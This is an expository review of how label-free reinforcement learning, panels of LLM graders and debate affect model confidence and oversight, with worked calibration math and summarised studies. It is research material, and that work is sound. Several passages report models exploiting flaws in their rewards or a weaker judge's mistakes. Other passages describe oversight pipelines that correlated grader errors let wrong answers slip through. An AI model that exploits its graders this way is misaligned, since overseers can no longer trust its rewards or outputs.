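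Suppose a model answers many two-choice questions, giving one answer in 60% of its samples on each, and this majority answer is right on 80% of the questions. Before training, a single sample is right 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). After three rounds, it is right 78% of the time because the model gives the same majority answers more consistently.

The model's confidence in its majority answer, measured by agreement among its samples, rises from 60% to 97% over three rounds, while that answer remains right on 80% of questions. The model starts out underconfident by 20 points, is calibrated after one round, and is overconfident by 17 points after three. If the majority answer had been right on only 40% of questions, the same three rounds would have lowered single-sample accuracy from 48% to 41%.

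In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that the most common answer's share of the model's answers converges to 100%, provided that the most common answer never changes and every update raises its share. They extend the analysis to certainty rewards and conclude that all such rewards sharpen the model's starting distribution. Whether this helps depends on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness.

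### Rise and fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, its accuracy on three sets of competition problems matched or exceeded that of a model trained with the true answers. Later, its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising.

They then compared five confidence rewards and tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

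The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting declined slowly, as did self-certainty, which rewards token probabilities that are far from uniform. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. At 0.9 per token, a ten-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token response has a probability of 0.00003. Entropy-based rewards are averaged over tokens, so the model could raise them by repeating predictable text.

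He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a certainty reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more certain but didn't change whether its top answer was correct. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

In runs of 600 steps each, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Training on the 40 problems of a 2023 mathematics competition, without their answers, improved accuracy on those problems and on a harder competition. He et al. suggest that a model can fit a few problems through small, local changes. They found that the model moved less than half as far from its starting point when trained on 32 problems as when trained on 512.

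An extreme test trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. Its accuracy on other problems still improved, but after 100 steps its votes on the training problems were nearly unanimous and never right. "Safe" here means that test accuracy doesn't collapse, so a "safe" model can still become almost certain of wrong answers.

How long the rewards stay accurate also depends on the starting model. With majority voting on DAPO-17k, the share of rewards that matched the true ones fell to almost zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 0.8 for a version of the Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose a short voting run as a test for choosing a base model. Checking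 whether the rewards match the true ones requires the answers, although they describe the test as label-free.

### Why collapse spreads across problems

The vote calculation treats each question separately, so it can't explain why 512 problems are more dangerous than 128, or why some collapsed models give the same answer to every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes both to the parameters that problems share.

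In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, "+" and "−", and the log-odds of "+" on problem i are z_i = u_i + λv. The parameter u_i affects only that problem. The parameter v affects all of them, like a general preference for a particular number, and λ sets how strongly. Majority voting changes z_i at an average rate of

(η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ²⟨F⟩,

where η is the learning rate, N is the number of problems, F is the push from voting on one problem, and ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all problems.

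The term with 1/N increases the model's confidence in the answer it currently rates most likely on each problem. This term shrinks as N grows, because training visits each problem less often. The term with λ² pushes the model towards the same answer on every problem and doesn't shrink as N grows.

If half the problems favour "+" and half favour "−", their pushes on v cancel at first, but random sampling soon tips v slightly, say towards "+". Problems that favour "+" then push harder and those that favour "−" push more weakly, which tips v further. With three samples per problem, this feedback continues while the model gives its most likely answers less than about 79% of the time. Above that level, a shared push fades. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on its answers, so the shared push has more time to grow.

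Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² ln(F_max/F_start)),

where F_start is the push at the model's starting confidence and F_max is the largest possible push. Ding estimated the 2.6 from simulations. For λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the formula gives about 500 problems, and the simulated transition was at 536. Below it, accuracy stayed near its starting level. Above it, the model gave one answer to everything and accuracy fell to chance, even though the majority had started out right on 80% of problems.

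Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare the sums of two groups of digits. One version had a structure that prevented any parameter change from moving all answers the same way, and it never collapsed until Ding added a shared bias. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the formula is less useful for forecasting. Ding trained the networks briefly with true labels, then used their state to predict whether voting would make them collapse. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and they usually underestimated the risk of collapse.

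Ding also tried rewarding the network for using both answers equally often across a batch. This stopped it from giving the same answer to everything, but its answers then followed another pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance. A developer who checks only that answers remain varied could miss this failure.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Rewarding a model's confidence does improve its accuracy at first. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT with six models on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Some of such a gain can come from learning the required answer format, so they also trained models with a reward for format alone. RENT did better than the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons, and the format reward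 raised AIME accuracy to only 15.6%.

On all but one benchmark, the RENT models were trained and tested on the same questions, though training did not use the answers. The AIME set has only 30 questions, well within the range that He and colleagues found safe. RENT looks weaker on a larger training set. In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 14,000 problems and averaged its scores on eight tests. The average rose from 44.9 to 47.1 with RENT, to 50.2 with majority voting and to 53.5 with true answers.

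Training on majority votes can even correct answers that the majority got wrong, which shouldn't happen if training only makes the model more likely to give its most common answer to each question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by the fact that each update combines gradients from hundreds of problems. They estimate that a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong vote has little effect there. Wrong votes do harm mainly if many of them push the model in the same direction.

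A hundred pushes of size 1 typically add up to about 10 if their directions are unrelated, but to 100 if they all point the same way. The pushes from right answers partly share a direction, so their total grows faster with batch size than the total from unrelated errors.

Wilson and colleagues compared the update from each reward with the update from true answers, using the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction. The estimates correct for the random choice of problems and can slightly exceed 1.

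| Reward | Responses given the wrong reward | Cosine with true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, some flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers, more flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| A trained reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.902 |

Random flips left the direction unchanged, but the same number of errors nearly ruined it when they followed a common rule. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that a grader's mistakes do the most damage when a model can exploit them everywhere with one habit. The result also suggests that self-certainty does worse than voting here because it favours the same kind of response on every problem.

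Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority voting. They kept 134 hard problems out of training, and the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them at the start. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

Training with true answers still worked better than training with majority rewards. On all 500 test problems, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with true answers. On the training problems, the average share of samples that agreed with the majority was higher than accuracy, and the difference grew from 0.09 to 0.15 with majority rewards but stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 with true answers. This difference isn't quite a calibration gap because it can't be negative, since the winning answer always has at least as many votes as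 the right one. But its growth shows that the model was putting more weight on wrong majorities.

These results do not rule out eventual collapse. Over nine early steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The training runs were also far shorter than the 1,000 steps after which He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed. Shared parameters can spread what the model learns from correct votes, but also a bias once enough votes lean the same way.

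### Models that label their own preferences

Yuan and colleagues introduced *self-rewarding language models* in 2024. The model writes several responses to a prompt, ranks them itself and trains with DPO on the best and worst. The new model then repeats the process.

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) identified hard labels as a weakness of this loop. When two responses are about equally good, the model must still mark one as better, and the loss treats that nearly arbitrary choice as certain. The paper warned that this could produce "overconfident mistakes" that would carry over into the next round. In its version of the loop, a response's score is its log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the original one, so the model favors the responses whose likelihood training has already raised most.

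Their remedy uses disagreement between successive models as a sign of doubt. The current and previous models each rank the same five responses, which form ten pairs. If the two models order eight of the pairs the same way, the consistency C is 0.8. With d as the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

−C log σ(d) − (1 − C) log σ(−d).

The consistency C acts as a soft label, so when C is 0.8, the training target is a score difference of 1.39. But the training program averages C over all prompts in a round, so it softens the labels for clear preferences and near ties equally.

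Wang and colleagues ran five rounds with Llama-3 and averaged its accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tests.

| Method | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |

Without CREAM, accuracy fell further with each round. CREAM prevented most of the damage but stopped improving after three rounds. It helped the weaker Llama-2 less. That model started at 49.4% accuracy, and after two rounds it scored 40.1% with plain self-rewarding, 50.5% with CREAM and 59.4% with an outside reward model that also had access to correct answers.

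The consistency measure is limited because a model and its predecessor are likely to share mistakes. In the second round C was already 0.92, so the labels were almost hard again, yet the model ranked at most 70% of test pairs correctly. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and ranking but not calibration, so the results don't show how much overconfidence remained.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the preferences Mistral-7B gave when prompted as a judge with those implied by its change in log-probabilities. Over three rounds, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. The paper's method trains only on pairs where the two agree, and it raised the model's win rate on a test of general instructions by 14%. But it also includes a term that makes both sets of preferences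 more confident, so it could strengthen a mistake they share.

### Letting a proof checker decide

Du and colleagues also tried to improve majority voting without outside evidence. Their method holds a second vote after temporarily training the model away from its favourite responses, then picks the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. An answer with 60% and then 10% scores 0.17, so it loses to one with 30% both times, which scores 0.30. On Qwen3-8B-Base this raised the average score from 50.2 to 50.9, still well short of the 53.5 from true answers. (Votes among different models are another option, but they can share mistakes too.)

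Outside evidence can also determine the reward. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to choose a candidate answer. A separate system translates the problem and that answer into the formal language of Lean, a proof checker, and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, every response with that answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. Checking one candidate takes much less computation than checking all of them.

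The check is often inconclusive, which may mean that the answer is wrong or that the translation or the search for a proof failed. In these cases, Chen and colleagues ignore the winning answer and reward the more popular of the remaining ones. Giving every response a reward of zero would be safe, but the model would learn nothing from the problem.

Suppose five of eight responses give answer A, two give B and one gives C, and Lean can't verify A. Under the method's formula, each B response gets about +0.11, C gets −0.20 and each A response gets −0.002. The method therefore barely penalizes the unverified majority answer and mostly moves the model from C towards B, without any evidence that B is right. If all eight responses agree on an answer that Lean can't verify, every reward is zero, so the method can't correct the errors the model is most confident in.

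Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores on nine tests of mathematics, coding and general ability.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Entropy | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Lean, zero if undecided | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
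| Lean, majority if undecided | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL beat majority voting with all three models and roughly matched training with true answers. Models trained with majority voting quickly settled on one answer per problem, while those trained with JURY-RL kept producing varied answers, so agreement among their samples was less likely to become inflated.

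Under Chen and colleagues' formulas, the scheme that rewards the majority answer when Lean is undecided in fact rewards it whether or not Lean accepts it, just as plain majority voting does. Yet the two schemes' scores differ by more than seven points on Qwen2.5-7B. Random variation between runs or an unreported difference in the set-up must explain this gap, and either could also account for part of JURY-RL's advantage of one to three points. The first scheme's poor scores are therefore doubtful evidence for Chen and colleagues' claim that rewarding an unverified majority speeds up collapse.

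The checker makes mistakes too. Lean itself is reliable, but it can verify a proof of a statement that doesn't match the original problem. Of the answers the checker accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. The checker accepted 88.0% of right answers and the judge 96.1%. If 60% of the candidates were right, as in the pool of 1,000 answers, the checker would pass about 24% of wrong answers and the judge about 46%, giving Youden indices of 0.64 and 0.50.

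## Do panels of graders and debates correct overconfidence?

In *scalable oversight*, developers use models to help check other models' work when people can't easily check it themselves. One method is to put several graders on a panel and trust the verdicts they agree on. Another is to have two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Both methods can catch mistakes that a single grader would miss. But graders share many of their mistakes, so their agreement can make a pipeline far too confident. Debate has helped human judges more consistently than it has helped model judges.

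### What agreement is worth

Suppose half of all answers are right, and a grader gives the correct verdict 90% of the time on right and wrong answers alike. If it passes an answer, the odds that the answer is right are 9 to 1. If a second, equally accurate and independent grader also passes it, the odds rise to 81 to 1, and a third raises them to 729 to 1. Agreement among three such graders would therefore justify about 99.9% confidence.

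The multiplication works only if the graders' errors are independent. Three copies of one grader would always agree, so their agreement would justify no more than 90% confidence. For a case in between, suppose all the graders give one shared verdict 30% of the time, which is right 90% of the time, and otherwise judge independently.

| Graders that all pass the answer | Justified confidence, independent errors | Justified confidence, partly shared errors |
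|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 96.2% |

When three graders share errors, the verdicts they all agree on are wrong 3.8% of the time, about 28 times as often as they would be if the errors were independent, and the third grader makes these verdicts little more reliable.

For two graders, a short formula gives the chance that both pass a wrong answer. If their false positive rates are b₁ and b₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on wrong answers, the chance is

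b₁b₂ + ρ√(b₁(1 − b₁)b₂(1 − b₂)).

The first term is the chance that both graders would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is what correlation adds. If each grader has a 10% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the chance is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%, compared with 1% for independent errors. The chance that both are wrong can't exceed the lower of the two error rates, because the more accurate grader has to be wrong too.

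Of the 1,000 answers used earlier, 600 are right and 400 are wrong. One such grader would pass 540 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 6.9% of the filtered data would be wrong. If two graders must both pass an answer and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 502 right answers and 15 wrong ones would get through, so 2.9% of the filtered data would be wrong. The second grader improves the data, but a developer who assumed the errors were independent would expect only 4 wrong answers to get through.

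Most of the 15 answers that remain got past the second grader because it shares a weakness with the first, so a model in training may learn to produce more answers like them.

### Counting effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a real panel contains. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

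The measure comes from survey statistics. If k votes each have variance σ² and every two of them have correlation φ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine-judge panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges with the same average correlation would have about 1.95. Adding more judges at that correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

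The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error rates, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The real judges all agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with roughly 0.02% if the judges had been independent. A pipeline that set its confidence to the share of votes would assign 100% to these verdicts, although only 90.9% were right. Unanimous agreement was still informative, because the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge disagreed.

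The panel also barely beat its best member, which scored 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The panel did beat its average member, which scored about 67.5% on the first set, so it offers some protection to a developer who lacks the labelled examples needed to find the best judge.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the result was similar on RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two responses and each item had a fixed correct answer. The panel had 1.99 effective votes there and scored 92.7%, while its best member scored 95.5%.

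Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature barely changed the effective number of votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. More elaborate ways of combining votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Every judge was wrong on 51 of the items, and no weighting scheme can correct those.

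### Why different models make the same mistakes

Correlated errors are common well beyond judging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures.

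Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form, it is

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

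On yes/no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, they exceed the expected agreement by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and distinguishes between different wrong answers. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

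This affects grading because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. When Qwen2.5-72B graded answers without a reference, it passed 71% of those from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. (Similarity also reduces what a strong student gains from a weak teacher's labels.)

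Both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on the same submissions and criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, the three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

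Part of this overlap may come from a difference in standards. On most of the rating scales, Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than the human raters whose scores counted as correct, so their shared severity would be counted as shared error. A developer who wants the grader to match people's ratings has the same problem whatever the cause.

The overlap limits the value of a *cascade*, in which a cheap grader keeps its confident verdicts and passes the rest to a second grader. The cheap grader's confident mistakes never reach the second grader, which would usually have repeated them. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct labels to choose the confidence cut-offs, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. Using each company's more expensive model as the second grader didn't help much either. Cascades did save money, since the language models cost at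 least 16 times as much as the decision models.

Errors in forecasts about world events seem to be even more correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The correlation therefore partly reflects how hard the events were to predict. A clearer sign of shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, a bias that averaging their forecasts would not remove.

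### Does mixing model families help?

A common precaution is to choose graders from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They had the models judge whether claims were true or false and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim.

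One study compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using *probes*, small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

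Lower correlation did so little because it affects only the second term of the formula for joint errors, and that term made up about half of the shared error in this study. In the example with 10% error rates, reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the joint error from 3.7% to 2.8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 and reducing both error rates by a third lowers it to 2.3%. A grader from another family can therefore be a bad choice if it is less accurate.

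The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, varying much more than the family averages. A developer would learn more by measuring the errors of a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

Because the models shared errors, their agreement was an unreliable sign of truth. Gorbett and colleagues also looked at the models' direct yes/no answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes too often. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. On a fourth, which contained simple statements such as comparisons of two numbers, the figure was below 3%. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so graders that reason before answering may be more accurate.

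### Catching contradictions without labels

Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing this, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they have made the same mistake.

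Suppose two models judge 100 of these pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the check finds a contradiction. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so the check finds no contradiction. The check therefore shows shared errors on at least 6% of the pairs, when the real figure is 10%.

In the 4 undetected cases, which the researchers call *shared flips*, both models are wrong, but they are consistent and agree with each other, as they would if they were right. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on such a pair would turn a shared mistake into a shared success without changing any verdict, so no method that uses only unlabelled verdicts can tell the two apart without further assumptions.

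The check also works worst on the most consistent graders, which seem the most trustworthy. When graders answered directly and their answers were corrected for the yes bias, the check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Training the probes on both claims in each pair made them more consistent, and on one dataset the check found only 5% of their shared errors. On the three datasets where direct answers shared the most errors, the check gave lower bounds of 2% to 11% on the share of jointly accepted claims that were false, while the true share was 8% to 37%. The check also requires pairs in which exactly one claim is true, which are easy to write for numerical comparisons but hard to write for the quality of an essay.

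Confidence scores can help find some of the false claims that two probes both accept. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims both probes accepted by the lower of the two confidence scores. Among the 10% of claims with the lowest scores, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both probes accepted. But a more accurate probe did better than any method that combined two models. Its AUROC was 0.90 for finding the false claims among those that two weaker probes had accepted.

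### When both debaters expect to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater is meant to point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would not have found alone.

The debaters themselves are badly calibrated. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of three speeches, each debater privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to 100%, and the average over all debaters should be 50%.

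| Debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that their chance is 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident of winning. Telling the debaters that their chance of winning was exactly 50% removed the initial overconfidence on average, and no debate then ended with both sides above 75%. But confidence still rose during the debates, mostly between the first and second speeches.

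Part of the increase may come from when debaters stated their confidence. Each did so right after writing a speech and before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always seen one more speech from its own side than from the other. A calibrated debater would allow for the speech it hadn't seen. Models also give more credit to answers in their own turns of a conversation, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, and a debater's turns are filled with arguments for its own side.

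A debater's confidence doesn't have to affect the judge's. In a typical debate, the judge reads the speeches but never sees the debaters' private confidence estimates. If both sides sound equally sure, their confidence gives the judge no reason to favour either one. Overconfidence would matter more if only one side spoke, or if a pipeline used a debater's own estimate to decide whether to keep its answer.

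### How sure is the judge afterwards?

Early results for debate were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a judge answer a question about a short story that only the two debaters could read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, the judge questioned a single model that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and accuracy was 54% for model judges and 78% for human judges.

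After a debate, human judges were underconfident, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. In some cases, GPT-4-Turbo was more than 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed when the two answers swapped places. Human confidence was useful for filtering verdicts. After debates without questions from the judge, human judges were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

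For people, debate can improve calibration as well as accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measured human judges' confidence before and after a debate or a consultancy, in which they listened to one adviser. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and much worse after consultancy. Consultancy left them overconfident, especially in the verdicts they were surest about.

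A judge's calibration matters even more when its confidence is used as a training reward. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to debate against itself. Their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, gave overconfident probabilities when asked for them, so they fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts, which made it more accurate and better calibrated.

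They then compared speeches written at the same point in a debate. The training target for preferring the first of two speeches is σ(7(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the judge's average final confidence in the debater's side after each speech. Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 0.80. If an overconfident judge gave 0.99 instead of 0.8, the target would rise to 0.94, so the debater's training labels would include the judge's excess confidence.

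Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, even though the training did not use the correct answers. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge gave no such improvement. After training, the debaters quoted more of the story and the consultant repeated itself more.

Most of the benefit of debate came from hearing both sides rather than from the exchange between them. Judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% with a debate. They were right 75% of the time when they read arguments for both answers by consultants who never saw each other's speeches. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by asking for a separate argument for each answer.

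### Why debate helps some judges and not others

In those experiments, only the two debaters could read the story, so they had information the judge lacked. In practice, a debater may instead be more capable than its judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters, arguing about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges were 507 people, counted across all the experiments, and eight less capable models.

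Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than two in five verdicts wrong. Consultancy made no significant difference. The starting accuracy was below chance partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic. After the debate, highly confident verdicts were more reliable than the others, and people who had started with less confidence gained more accuracy.

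Debate had mixed results for model judges. With no instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could still be chance. A judge that picks one of two answers passes right answers at a rate equal to its accuracy and wrong answers at one minus that rate. Its Youden index, J, is the difference between these rates, or twice the accuracy minus 1. GPT-5.2's J rose from 0.70 to 0.81, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 0.71 to 0.58. Both judges would still push a student towards right answers on average, but debate would make Claude Sonnet 4 a worse source of rewards.

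*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such differences, based on code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. One model proposes an answer and another criticises it. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two combinations of models where debate didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less often once a critic had spoken. Adding a model can therefore make the judge less careful and more likely to miss errors.

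Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in that study, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less compute. Before using debate to produce rewards, a developer can compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's on a small labelled set and test whether the judge still checks answers after reading a critique.

Carro and colleagues also had panels judge debates. With human judges, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried. With model judges, no form of voting or discussion significantly improved the panel's accuracy, even with more judges.

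Discussion between model judges could turn a split vote, which is a useful warning to the developer, into a unanimous mistake. Outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs, even when the judges who were right had reported more confidence at the start. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, so variety may help more when judges discuss their verdicts than when they only vote.

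Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 experiments that used debate to train models. In one, a weaker model judged the debates. Accuracy on mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, models trained through debate exploited flaws in their rewards less than models trained on ordinary feedback from another model.

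## How can confidence errors be measured and corrected in practice?

A developer who adds more graders or a debate still doesn't know how many errors get through. To find out, the developer needs *trusted labels*, which are verdicts they are willing to treat as correct. These come from people, an answer key, or a slower and stricter check such as a much larger test suite. They usually cost far more than a judge's verdicts, so it matters where in the pipeline the developer uses them.

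### Measuring the grader

The first step is to run the grader on answers with trusted labels and count how many right answers and how many wrong answers it passes. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it changes with the mix of right and wrong answers, even if the grader stays the same. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing judges by the Youden index, J, which doesn't depend on that mix.

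With the two rates, the developer can correct a pass rate:

true accuracy = (pass rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1).

The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader fails, and the denominator is J. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. For the lenient judge, which fails 25% of wrong answers, it recovers the true rate of 60% from the pass rate of 87.6%, as it did earlier for a policy's learned confidence.

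Dividing by a J of 0.21 magnifies errors in the pass rate almost fivefold, and errors in the measured rates have a similar effect. If the true negative rate is 0.25, measuring it as 0.30 gives a corrected accuracy of 68%, and measuring it as 0.20 gives 48%. A developer who estimates this rate from 100 wrong answers would be off by five percentage points or more about a quarter of the time.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, give a confidence interval that covers all three sources of error. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval is the corrected accuracy plus or minus

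(1.96/J) √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − A)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + A² r(1 − r)/m₁].

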